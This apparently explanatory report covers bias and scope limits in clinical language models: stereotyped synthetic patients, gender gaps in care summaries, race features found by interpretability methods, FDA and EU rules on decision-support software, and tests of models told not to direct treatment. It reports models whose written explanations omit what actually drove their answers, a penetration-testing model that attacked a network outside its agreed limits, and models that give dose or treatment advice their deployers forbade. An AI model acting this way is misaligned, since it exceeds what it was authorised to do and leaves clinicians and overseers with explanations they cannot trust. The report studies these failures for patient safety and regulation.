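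Llama 3 wrote four of the nine rewrites and also classified the answers. Its colourful versions were longer than the originals, and a more dramatic description of pain might reasonably change a doctor's advice. That objection doesn't apply to the changes to spaces and capital letters, which a simple program made.

In a separate test on 1,333 diagnostic cases, seven of the rewrites reduced accuracy by about 7% on average. Accuracy fell by 7.5% when the models read a written case and by 7.6% when they questioned a simulated patient over several turns. These figures don't support Gourabathina and colleagues' conclusion that conversation makes the problem worse.

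### Stereotyped patients

When a user asks for an example of a patient with a disease, the model has to choose the patient's identity. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, asked GPT-4 for 1,000 cases of each of 18 conditions. Of its patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, 97% were Black and 81% were Black women. Both groups have a higher risk, but GPT-4 greatly exaggerated it. For COVID-19 and colon cancer, which affect men and women at similar rates, it mostly described men.

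Instructing GPT-4 to be fair did not solve the problem. Asking it to consider how common the disease was in each group made little difference, and when asked to avoid bias, it produced too many women and Black patients for every condition compared with the real figures.

In 2026, *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* repeated the test with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which produced 36,000 cases between them. The study calculates misrepresentation as follows:

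Misrepresentation = group's share of the generated cases − group's share of real US patients with the condition

If 60% of the generated HIV patients are Black and the real share is 40%, the misrepresentation is +20 percentage points. The table shows the median over the 18 conditions.

| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | +44 | +31 |
| White | −8 | −21 |
| Hispanic | −14 | −9 |
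| Asian | −5 | −4 |

The median for Black patients was +15 for GPT-4, so the newer models did worse. But results varied widely by condition, ranging from −12 to +75 for Black patients with o3-mini. The same difference in percentage points can also represent very different relative increases. A rise from 40% to 60% makes a group 1.5 times as common, while a rise from 5% to 25% makes it five times as common.

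Stereotyped cases could teach students to overlook a disease in patients who don't fit the stereotype. According to Ahsan and colleagues, about 66% of people with rheumatoid arthritis are women, or roughly two for every man. In Zack and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 described 38 women for every man. A student who learned only from those cases would underestimate a man's risk, relative to a woman's, by a factor of nearly 20.

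A model trained on synthetic records could learn the errors in them, such as the wrong balance of men and women with a disease. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* examined records that seven models generated for 20 diseases. In the five models that produced mostly usable records, the balance of men and women was significantly wrong for 17 or 18 diseases. Pre-eclampsia and prostate cancer, which each affect only one sex, were the usual exceptions. Two smaller models seemed less biased, mainly because many of their records were invalid.

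Similar associations can affect diagnosis. Zack and colleagues gave GPT-4 a case of glandular fever in a sexually active teenager with a sore throat. The model ranked the correct diagnosis first for every White patient but for only 64% of Hispanic and Asian men and 84% of Black men, often putting gonorrhoea first instead. These prompts stated the patient's race. Nobody has shown that the cases a model invents predict how it will treat real patients.

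### What a summary leaves out

Zack and colleagues expected summaries to be less prone to bias, because the model works from information it is given. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, found that bias in summaries depended on the model. He took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London and made a male and a female version of each. Four models summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and BART and T5, both from 2019.

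Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women on any measure. BART and T5 showed some, and Gemma showed the most. Gemma used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. It often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes...") and a man's by describing his needs. In one pair of summaries, Gemma wrote that the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" and that the woman had "subsequent health complications".

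The overall difference was smaller than these examples suggest. Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men than for women. Rickman also checked whether the models had invented any of 54 diagnoses and found only 18 cases in about 1.6 million opportunities. Gemma was therefore mostly leaving out women's conditions rather than inventing conditions for men.

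A care manager who reads only the summary could underestimate a woman's needs without thinking about her gender. A second model that used the summary to recommend services could make the same mistake, even if someone had first replaced "Mrs" and "she" with neutral words. Rickman did not test whether the summaries changed anyone's care. The records were also short, 500 words at most, and larger current models may behave differently.

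### Comparing errors among real patients

A hospital can look for hidden proxies by comparing the model's errors across groups of real patients. The model doesn't need race as an input, but the hospital needs to record it separately and match it to the results. Zack and colleagues cite a model trained on clinical notes whose 30-day readmission predictions were significantly worse for Black patients than for other groups.

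Such comparisons require many patients. Suppose a triage model misses 30 of 200 urgent Black patients (15%) and 80 of 800 urgent White patients (10%). The 95% confidence interval for that five-point gap runs from just below zero to about 10 points, so even 1,000 urgent cases may be too few to tell whether the gap is real. Error rates alone also don't show why a gap exists, because the two groups may differ in their illnesses or in how complete their records are. Rewriting individual notes can then help show which details affect the model's answer.

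The hospital also needs a reliable way to decide which patients were urgent. Past triage levels have the same weakness as doctors' past decisions about pain. Zhang cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which Black men were 41% more likely than White women to be given too low a priority by the existing triage process. Patients' later outcomes would be a better guide, though they also depend on the care the patients received.

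### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can examine how it represents identity while it reads a note. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features that each respond to particular kinds of text. They searched two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, for features that predicted whether a patient was Black or White. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model.

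Only 4.3% of the notes stated the patient's race. But if a tenth of the patients were Black and doctors had stated race only for them, 43% of Black patients' notes would have stated it, and those mentions alone could produce an AUROC of about 0.72. The text that activated the features is clearer evidence of stereotyping, because it included mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration as well as "African American".

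Ahsan and Wallace then artificially increased this feature's activity, which is called steering, and asked the models whether each of 500 hospital patients was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Steering with features for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 points in the larger one.

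These effects are probably much larger than any in ordinary use. The researchers chose the steering strength partly by how many "yes" answers it produced. The feature also responded to violence and prison, so increasing it may have suggested more than the patient's race.

Ahsan and colleagues used a related method, activation patching, to test OLMo 7B on notes without gender labels. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety and replaced words such as "she" and "female" with "patient". They then copied the model's internal activity for "Male" or "Female" from a separate sentence into its processing of each summary. The model predicted a risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often when they inserted "Female". A similar test of race gave a gap of 8.3 points between Black and White patients, but the gap varied considerably with the wording of the question.

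Bias can be hard to remove even after the feature linked to it is found. When Ahsan and Wallace switched off the race feature, the share of Black patients in invented cases of cocaine abuse fell from 88% to 46%, whereas a written instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it only to 64%. On more realistic clinical tasks, switching off several race features had almost no effect, while an instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of five tests and overcorrected in the fifth. Race may be intertwined with clinical concepts in real notes, so removing it completely could also remove information the model needs.

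### Whether the explanation mentions race

In the belligerence test, Ahsan and Wallace also asked the models to explain their answers. None of the explanations cited race, even though steering had changed the answers. In one example, the model wrote "African American" in the race field, as instructed, but justified its answer by citing stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication. A clinician reading that explanation would have no reason to suspect that anything else had affected the answer.

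Models sometimes mention identity, as GPT-4o did when Mount Sinai's team questioned its mental health recommendations and DeepSeek-R1 did when it chose its invented patients. In both cases identity was an explicit part of the task, because the prompt stated it or the model had to choose it. When a model infers race from a note, its explanation may be much less informative. An auditor can treat a mention of race as a warning. If the explanation doesn't mention race, the auditor still needs to change the suspected proxy and compare the answers before concluding that race had no effect.

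## What is outside a clinical model's scope, and who decides?

Four limits define a clinical language model's scope. The maker states the intended use, and evaluators find out which tasks the model does reliably. The hospital or company that deploys the model can set narrower instructions, and the law reserves some acts, such as prescribing, for licensed people. Advice can be within some of these limits and outside others, so anyone who claims that a model exceeded its scope needs to specify which limit it crossed.

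### One dose change, four limits

Suppose Daniel Osei, aged 71, takes 5 mg of warfarin a day to prevent a stroke. Warfarin slows blood clotting. Too much can cause serious bleeding and too little may not prevent a clot, so clinicians adjust the dose using a blood test called the INR. Mr Osei's INR should be between 2 and 3, and today it is 3.8. A model recommends cutting his weekly dose from 35 mg to 32.5 mg.

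Many clinicians would consider that reasonable. Whether it is in scope depends on the product that produced it and where someone was using it.

| Limit | Note-writing tool | Clinician's assistant | Patient chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maker's intended use | Outside, if the maker offers it only to record visits | Inside, if the maker offers it for treatment advice | Outside, if the maker says it is not for treatment |
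| Tested tasks | Outside, if testers checked only whether notes matched visits | Unknown until someone tests it on warfarin doses | Outside, if testers asked only general health questions |
| Deployer's instructions | Depends on whether the practice allows suggested orders | Outside, if the hospital forbids dose calculations | Depends on the company's standing instructions |
| Acts reserved by law | A prescriber has to approve the change | The user needs authority to change the dose | No licensed person is involved |

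A maker can offer an assistant for treatment advice in general without ever testing it on warfarin. A hospital could test a note-writing tool on 1,000 old INR results and find that it agreed with specialists, but the maker would still offer it only for writing notes.

Deployers often set the narrowest limit. Duke bans dose calculations in Scout's discharge summaries, so the new warfarin dose would be out of scope even if the arithmetic was right.

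The legal limit depends on who acts on the advice. In the US, a physician can change Mr Osei's dose, a pharmacist usually needs an agreement with a physician to do so, and a receptionist can't, even if the assistant gives all three the same answer. Mr Osei breaks no law if he changes the dose he takes himself, so a chatbot that advises him directly bypasses a safeguard that relies on restricting professionals.

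### The US test for decision-support software

Intended use largely determines whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, has authority over a product. Software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment is generally a device, and many devices need the FDA's permission before they go on sale. In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software functions that meet four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains with dozens of examples.

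Criterion 1 rules out software that analyses medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as the repeated readings of a continuous glucose monitor. Mr Osei's INR is a single laboratory result in his chart, so using it is allowed. A clinician would also want to know how his INR has changed over recent weeks, but the boundary is less clear for that trend. The FDA counts a day's series of troponin readings, which reveal heart damage, as a pattern, but it allows software to interpret a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry. Weekly INR results look more like the blood chemistry.

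Under criterion 2, the software must work from medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines and approved drug labels. Mr Osei's chart and a dosing guideline both qualify.

Criterion 3 requires the software to support a health professional's decision without directing it. A list of options, such as repeating the test next week or reducing the dose slightly, would pass, but a specific treatment output such as "Reduce to 32.5 mg a week" would fail. Software that makes recommendations to patients fails whatever form the advice takes. The FDA classes its closest example, a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose, as a device.

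Criterion 4 requires that the professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that makers describe the intended users and patients, the inputs, the sources, and how they developed and tested the algorithm. The software should also point out missing information about the patient. Urgency matters because time pressure makes people more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without examining it. A professional who sees an INR of 3.8 at a routine visit has time to check the guideline. If Mr Osei arrived in the emergency department with a bleed in his brain, the same assistant would probably fail this criterion.

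### What changed in January 2026

The criteria are in the statute, so the FDA could change only its interpretation of them. According to the law firm Covington (2026), critics of the 2022 guidance argued that it imposed conditions with no basis in the law and held back new products. The FDA replaced it on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a minor correction on 29 January.

The most important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation or risk score. The FDA still considers that a specific recommendation fails criterion 3. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. This policy, called enforcement discretion, gives makers less security than an exemption, because the software legally remains a device and the FDA could change its mind. The guidance pairs each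 example with a similar product that the FDA would still oversee:

| FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | FDA would still oversee |
| --- | --- |
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends one course of care for chronic low back pain | Does so for sudden back pain after an injury |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
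| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the image itself |

The guidance does not explain how a maker should establish that only one option is appropriate. The antibiotic example suggests a loose reading, since doctors can often choose between several suitable drugs. On a strict reading, the warfarin recommendation wouldn't qualify, because a clinician could also leave the dose unchanged and repeat the test.

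The FDA also moved urgency from criterion 3 to criterion 4. At a public briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an official explained that a warning about the next 24 hours does not automatically fail, because the test is whether the clinician has time to consider its basis (FDA, 2026). Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, which seems right for most products. But the new policy on single recommendations could determine whether a language model that tends to give one answer needs FDA clearance.

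### Why a general model fits the test badly

The test classifies each software function by its purpose, which works well for a calculator that does the same job every time. A general model has one text box and no fixed job. If a doctor asked it about Mr Osei three times, it might list options twice and name a dose once. The next user might be his daughter, someone attaching a heart tracing, or someone treating a haemorrhage. Any of these changes could make the product fail a criterion it had just met.

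Instructions can narrow the range of answers a model gives. But Gary Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania told Penn LDI, a health-policy institute there, that the two models his team tested gave device-like advice even when instructed not to.

Criterion 4 is also hard to apply to language models. A model answers partly from its weights, and nobody can list the texts behind a particular sentence. Its written reasons can also leave out what influenced the answer, as Ahsan and Wallace found. At the FDA's briefing, an official said that a function based on a language model may still meet criterion 4 if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendation. One workable interpretation is that the doctor needs enough evidence to check the recommendation, rather than an account of how the model produced it. That evidence would be easy to provide for a warfarin recommendation,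 where the model can quote the INR and the guideline, but much harder for a diagnosis drawn from 40 old notes.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Its proposed framework, as described by Covington (2026), ranks each function by what the software does and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of activity, from non-directive to fully autonomous. Explaining what an INR of 3.8 means would presumably rank below recommending a dose, and an agent that changed the prescription itself would rank highest. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the agency is also considering a form of evaluation loosely based on how clinicians qualify.

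Weissman suggests another route, authorising software for general decision support that is not tied to one condition, though he doubts that anyone yet knows how to ensure safety across such a broad range. Both ideas would bring the FDA closer to judging whether software can practise medicine, which in the US is mainly a matter for the states. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. The discussion paper does not settle that question or change current policy.

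Doctors and makers also disagree about responsibility. Groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold makers responsible for these devices' safety and performance, because makers are best placed to evaluate them, as Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports. By November, the agency had received hundreds of comments on its paper, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

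### The EU position

The EU has no equivalent of the four-part exemption. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if the maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment, whether the user is a doctor or a patient. A tool that only records what people said at a visit is probably not a device, but one that proposes a patient's next dose probably is.

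Software that informs treatment decisions generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could do. A warfarin dosing tool would probably be in class IIb or III, the two highest, because a serious overdose can kill. A company that changes the purpose of a device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, so a software supplier has reason not to turn a note-writing tool into a dosing assistant by rewriting its instructions.

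### What the FDA cleared UpDoc to do

A product from UpDoc, a California company, shows how narrow a permitted scope can be. HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) dates the product's clearance (K253281) to 23 December 2025. The FDA's database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, confirms the clearance and classifies the product as a drug dose calculator.

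The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* sets out the scope of UpDoc, a prescription product that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. The product is not for people with type 1 diabetes. A clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice, text or manual entry, and the software calculates instructions from the clinician's settings.

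UpDoc calls its platform the first FDA-cleared platform of its kind to include language models that talk to patients. The FDA's summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but not a language model. In September 2026, a spokesperson for HHS, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. UpDoc's claim and the spokesperson's statement could both be true in a sense if a language model handles the conversation while conventional software calculates the dose, and the FDA counts only the calculation as the device, but the public documents don't show whether this is the case.

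The FDA did not clear a model to set insulin doses on its own. The clearance covers a plan for later changes, including new languages, mealtime dosing and a higher maximum dose. Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose.

The evidence behind the clearance was also limited. UpDoc used the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The comparison device was an insulin system called d-Nav. The company submitted software documentation and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. The summary's entry for clinical studies is "Not applicable", so the clearance is little evidence that talking to the software improves patients' diabetes.

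A warfarin service could use the same design. Mr Osei's clinic would set the rule for adjusting his dose, ordinary software would apply it, and a language model would explain the result. The maker would need separate clearance, since UpDoc's covers only insulin for type 2 diabetes.

### State laws on licences and therapy

States license health professionals, and some have extended those rules to chatbots. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars companies from using terms in an AI system or its advertising that imply the system's advice comes from a licensed person. The boards that license doctors, nurses and other professionals can enforce it, and each use of a banned term is a separate violation. A company would break this law if its chatbot told Mr Osei it was his pharmacist. Because AB 489 covers only the false impression of a licence, it would not stop a chatbot that made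 clear it was a computer program from telling him to change his dose.

Illinois went further for mental health with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025 and allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and notes, but they need the client's written consent if the AI records or transcribes a session. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or communicate with clients as a therapist would, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. The maximum fine is $10,000 per violation. Self-help material is exempt if it does not claim to be therapy, so it is unclear whether the exemption covers a general chatbot that a user treats as a therapist.

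Federal permission may not protect a company from such a law. MedTech Dive reports that an FDA pilot exempts some digital products from premarket authorisation while their makers collect data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy in phone calls with an AI voice agent. Those calls could still be unlawful in Illinois, because the exemption covers device rules and does not give the software a licence to practise.

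States can also act under ordinary consumer-protection law. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general began investigating whether Meta's AI Studio and Character.AI had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools. This approach needs no new statute, but it targets misleading claims, so it would be less useful against a chatbot that is marketed honestly but gives bad advice.

Some state laws on AI in general may not survive. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* counts more than 200 across 48 states, most of them narrow. It also notes that a presidential order of December 2025 authorised the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

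### Is ChatGPT Health a medical device?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can upload their health records, and OpenAI offers it to help them understand test results, prepare for appointments and explore ways to stay healthy. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, argue that this disclaimer should not prevent FDA oversight. The agency can infer a product's intended use from its advertising, its design, the circumstances of its sale and the maker's knowledge of how customers use it. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their symptoms. Martin and Peile conclude that if it builds a product around their medical records without preventing them from seeking a diagnosis, diagnosis is part of the intended use.

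The FDA's regulation on intended use supports the first half of this argument, because it allows the agency to consider uses that a maker knows about but does not advertise. The second half is weaker, because search engines and medical encyclopaedias do not prevent people from diagnosing themselves either, and few would call them medical devices. The uploaded records are a better reason to treat ChatGPT Health differently, since they let it apply medical knowledge to a particular person. The argument would also be harder to make in the EU, whose medical device regulation defines a device's purpose mainly by the maker's labels, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation.

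Chatbot makers can point to their products' stated purpose and, so far, to the FDA's behaviour. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are currently outside the agency's purview. Yet under the January guidance, software that makes treatment recommendations to patients is a device. The two positions are consistent only if such chatbots are meant to provide information, as their makers say.

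Access to care is another argument for not regulating them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that generative AI devices could expand care in underserved communities and that badly designed rules could delay them. The Chamber also wants the FDA's framework to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. The point about access applies to ChatGPT Health, although the comments are not specifically about it. Martin and Peile expect people to use ChatGPT Health to avoid the time and cost of seeing a doctor, and warn that these people may accept false reassurance. But for someone who cannot afford the appointment, the alternative may be no advice at all. Whether such people end up better or worse off is an empirical question, which the legal definition of a device does not settle.

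Mr Osei's case shows how hard it would be to enforce the stated purpose. If he uploads his result and the chatbot explains that 3.8 is above his target range, it is helping him understand a test, as OpenAI intends. If he then asks what to do and it tells him to take half a tablet on Sundays, it is recommending treatment. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how to handle conversations that shift towards recommendations, according to the law firm Hall Render (2026). When a product has several functions, the agency can already regulate only the one that counts as a device, but here both functions share a text box and a user can move from one to the other by asking a single question.

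## How do models overstep their scope, and how often?

Nobody has measured how often clinical language models overstep their scope in real care. In tests, the rate depends mostly on what the user asks. Researchers told two models from 2024 not to direct treatment. Both followed the rule in their final answers about preventive care, but one broke it in 52% of its answers about emergencies and the other in all of them.

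### Why models go further than they should

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on ratings of its answers. Suppose a rater compares two replies to Mr Osei, who has asked what to do about his INR of 3.8. In one, the model gives a new warfarin dose, and in the other it explains that it can't advise on doses. Many raters would prefer the first if the dose looked sensible, and they may not know which product will use the model. The model learns a general habit of answering, which a hospital has to suppress with instructions. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, warns that chatbots are often inclined to please users at the expense of accuracy, according to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*.

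Training a model for one medical task doesn't remove its other abilities, so a model fine-tuned to write visit notes can still answer a question about warfarin. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that this conflicts with EU medical device rules, which require a maker to identify and control the risks of a defined product.

Models can also stop following instructions during a long session. The clearest recent examples come from penetration testing, in which a company has someone attack its own computers within agreed limits. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes one session in which a model had permission to test two internal networks, discovered a third and tested that as well. In another, the model suggested testing a network outside the limits and the human participant agreed. The model took this as authorisation and continued even after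 recognising that the network was not on the original list. A hospital assistant could make the same mistake if it offered to suggest a dose, which the hospital had banned, and treated a doctor's "yes" as permission. The model in the second session had not forgotten the limit, and two sessions are too few to estimate how often models overstep.

Missing information is another cause. Mr Osei's INR may have risen because he started an antibiotic on Monday, which would affect what he should do next. A model that names a dose without asking about other drugs is giving advice it can't properly support. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined 720 written answers from six models to patients asking how urgently they needed care. Only 37% of the answers included a direct question to the patient, ranging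 from 17% for Claude Opus to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. But 60% included conditional advice, such as going to hospital if a blood sugar reading was above a certain level, which partly makes up for not asking. These figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search.

Users often want more than the product offers, as Duke's nurses did when they asked a search tool for assessments. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that the public increasingly uses general-purpose models for clinical decisions, even though the models carry disclaimers against it. If a user asks for a dose and training has rewarded helpful answers, only the deployer's instructions keep the model from recommending one.

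### Two models told not to direct treatment

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested how well such instructions work. They told GPT-4 and Llama 3 to act as a doctor's office decision-support tool that the FDA had not authorised as a device. The tool was allowed to support a health professional but not to replace or direct their judgement. The prompt warned that naming a specific diagnosis or treatment would break this rule, especially in an emergency.

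Each model then received three requests in order: one about preventive care, one about an emergency, and a plea from a user who claimed to be "just an intern" and not to know what to do. The team ran this sequence five times in each of five specialties, so each percentage below represents 25 answers. They repeated the test with 48 examples from FDA guidance added to the prompt.

| Share of answers that were device-like | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, rules and examples | Llama 3, rules only | Llama 3, rules and examples |
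| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The 48 examples did not change the overall rates in emergencies. Llama 3 had a perfect score on preventive care, but with the rules alone, it began to give device-like advice in four of the 25 runs before replacing the text with an apology. A separate filter may have removed the advice, which the instructions had failed to prevent.

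Urgency explains the pattern better than instructions losing their effect over successive requests, since GPT-4 broke the rules less often on the third request than on the second. But urgency also made the test stricter, because the FDA guidance of the time treated advice about a time-critical emergency as a device function. Almost any useful answer about a cardiac arrest would therefore have counted against the model. The gap between 0% and 100% reflects both the models' behaviour and the FDA's definition of a device function.

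Five scenarios are also too few to establish a general rate, even with repeated runs. The researchers opened a new chat or browser window for each scenario, so they probably typed the rules as an ordinary message. Developers can instead put rules in a system prompt, which models usually give more weight. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on newer models, though it would take little time or money.

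Weissman and colleagues also sorted the emergency advice by who could safely act on it. The scenario was set in a doctor's office, but a member of the public could receive the same answers.

| Emergency | Advice only a trained clinician could follow | Advice a bystander could follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cardiac arrest (Llama 3) | Insert an intravenous line, give oxygen, record the heart's electrical activity | Call emergency services, give aspirin |
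| Sepsis (GPT-4) | Drain fluid from the abdomen, give intravenous antibiotics | Call emergency services, monitor the patient |
| Severe allergic reaction (GPT-4) | Prepare to insert a breathing tube | Call emergency services, give adrenaline |
| Stroke (Llama 3) | Give intravenous clot-dissolving drugs | Give aspirin |
| Opioid overdose (GPT-4) | None | Call emergency services, start CPR, give naloxone |

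Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, which is hard to accept for some of Llama 3's suggestions. Aspirin can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding, and a bystander can't tell which kind of stroke a patient is having. The published table also lists aspirin among Llama 3's suggestions for allergic reaction and opioid overdose. Aspirin treats neither condition and can worsen some allergic reactions.

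### Whether a disclaimer keeps an answer in scope

Models have largely stopped telling users that they are not doctors. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested 500 common health questions three times on each of 17 models. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022. The average was 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025.

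The team tested every model in early 2025, so the figures compare generations of models rather than what users saw each year. The team also defined disclaimers narrowly, counting only statements of the model's own limits, such as that it was not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to consult a doctor didn't count, although it may help a patient more. The team tested the models through their programming interfaces, which would not show a notice that a company displays beside the chat window.

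Disclaimers were never common in answers about drug safety and interactions, where Mr Osei would need one. GPT-3.5 Turbo included them in only 0.3% of those answers, compared with 80.7% of its answers about mental health.

Sharma and colleagues also report that the rate of disclaimers in answers to questions about medical images fell from 19.6% to 1.05%, but their figures for individual models don't support the lower number. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a disclaimer for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. The three other models from 2025 almost never included one, so the average across all four is about 10%, or about half the earlier rate.

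A disclaimer doesn't change what an answer recommends. "I am not a doctor, but take half a tablet on Sundays" is still an instruction to change a dose. The disclaimer might make Mr Osei more cautious, and it helps the maker argue that the product was never intended for treatment. But if the maker forbids dose advice, the answer breaks that limit with or without the disclaimer. The decline in disclaimers found by Sharma and colleagues is therefore evidence that models warn users less, but it doesn't show that they overstep more.

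### ChatGPT Health's advice on urgency

Two days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, researchers at Mount Sinai began testing its advice on how urgently patients needed care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 scenarios that gave symptoms and history, each written with and without further findings such as test results. The researchers also varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care, and collected 960 answers in total.

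The table shows the results for the half of the cases that had a single correct level of urgency, and for four textbook emergencies that the team added later.

| Correct advice | Answers | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor at home | 128 | Not possible | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 52% | Not possible |
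| Go now (textbook emergencies) | 128 | 0% | Not possible |

The study's best-known result, the 52% failure rate, comes from only two scenarios. One was a worsening asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 answers that were not urgent enough. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health gave the right advice every time for stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. Including those cases lowers the failure rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of the rate among real emergencies, because the researchers chose the cases.

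In borderline cases, reassurance from friends or family also increased departures from the usual recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3% of answers, though nearly all of these were still medically acceptable.

One reviewer wrote in the *Peer Review File* (2026) that the model seemed to handle emergencies better than the paper had first suggested. The reviewer also pointed out that most of the variations hardly affected the advice, so the 960 answers were not 960 separate tests. Another reviewer expected people with true emergencies to call an ambulance instead of opening a chatbot. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that the product is available at all hours, that OpenAI's own health benchmark includes emergency referrals, and that even rare failures can cause harm at the scale of its use.

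The prompt was also unusual because it required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message, and answer even if it would normally ask a question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same 60 written cases, without the variations, to six other models and changed the format.

| Format | Emergency answers scored as not urgent enough |
| --- | --- |
| Original prompt, with a required letter | 17% |
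| Message in a patient's style, with a written answer | 50% |
| Same message, with only a letter as the answer | 21% |

The written answers were less alarming than one would expect from the 50% figure. In the ketoacidosis case with symptoms only, models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones, seek care that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The judges scored only the main recommendation, so they counted this as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A doctor who reviewed two such answers considered both safe.

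Requiring a model to answer with a letter can also make it look worse. In a separate asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in four of 25 runs when limited to a letter, but recommended it in all 25 when it could write freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not have access to ChatGPT Health, so their results can't show that its original score was wrong. The doctor on their team also questioned whether the asthma case had to be an emergency, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that no experienced clinician would delay care for either condition.

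Newer models still make this kind of mistake. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5's advice for high-risk patients with breathing problems was not urgent enough in 8% of answers, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. Each percentage is based on 50 answers.

### Wrong advice and advice outside the purpose

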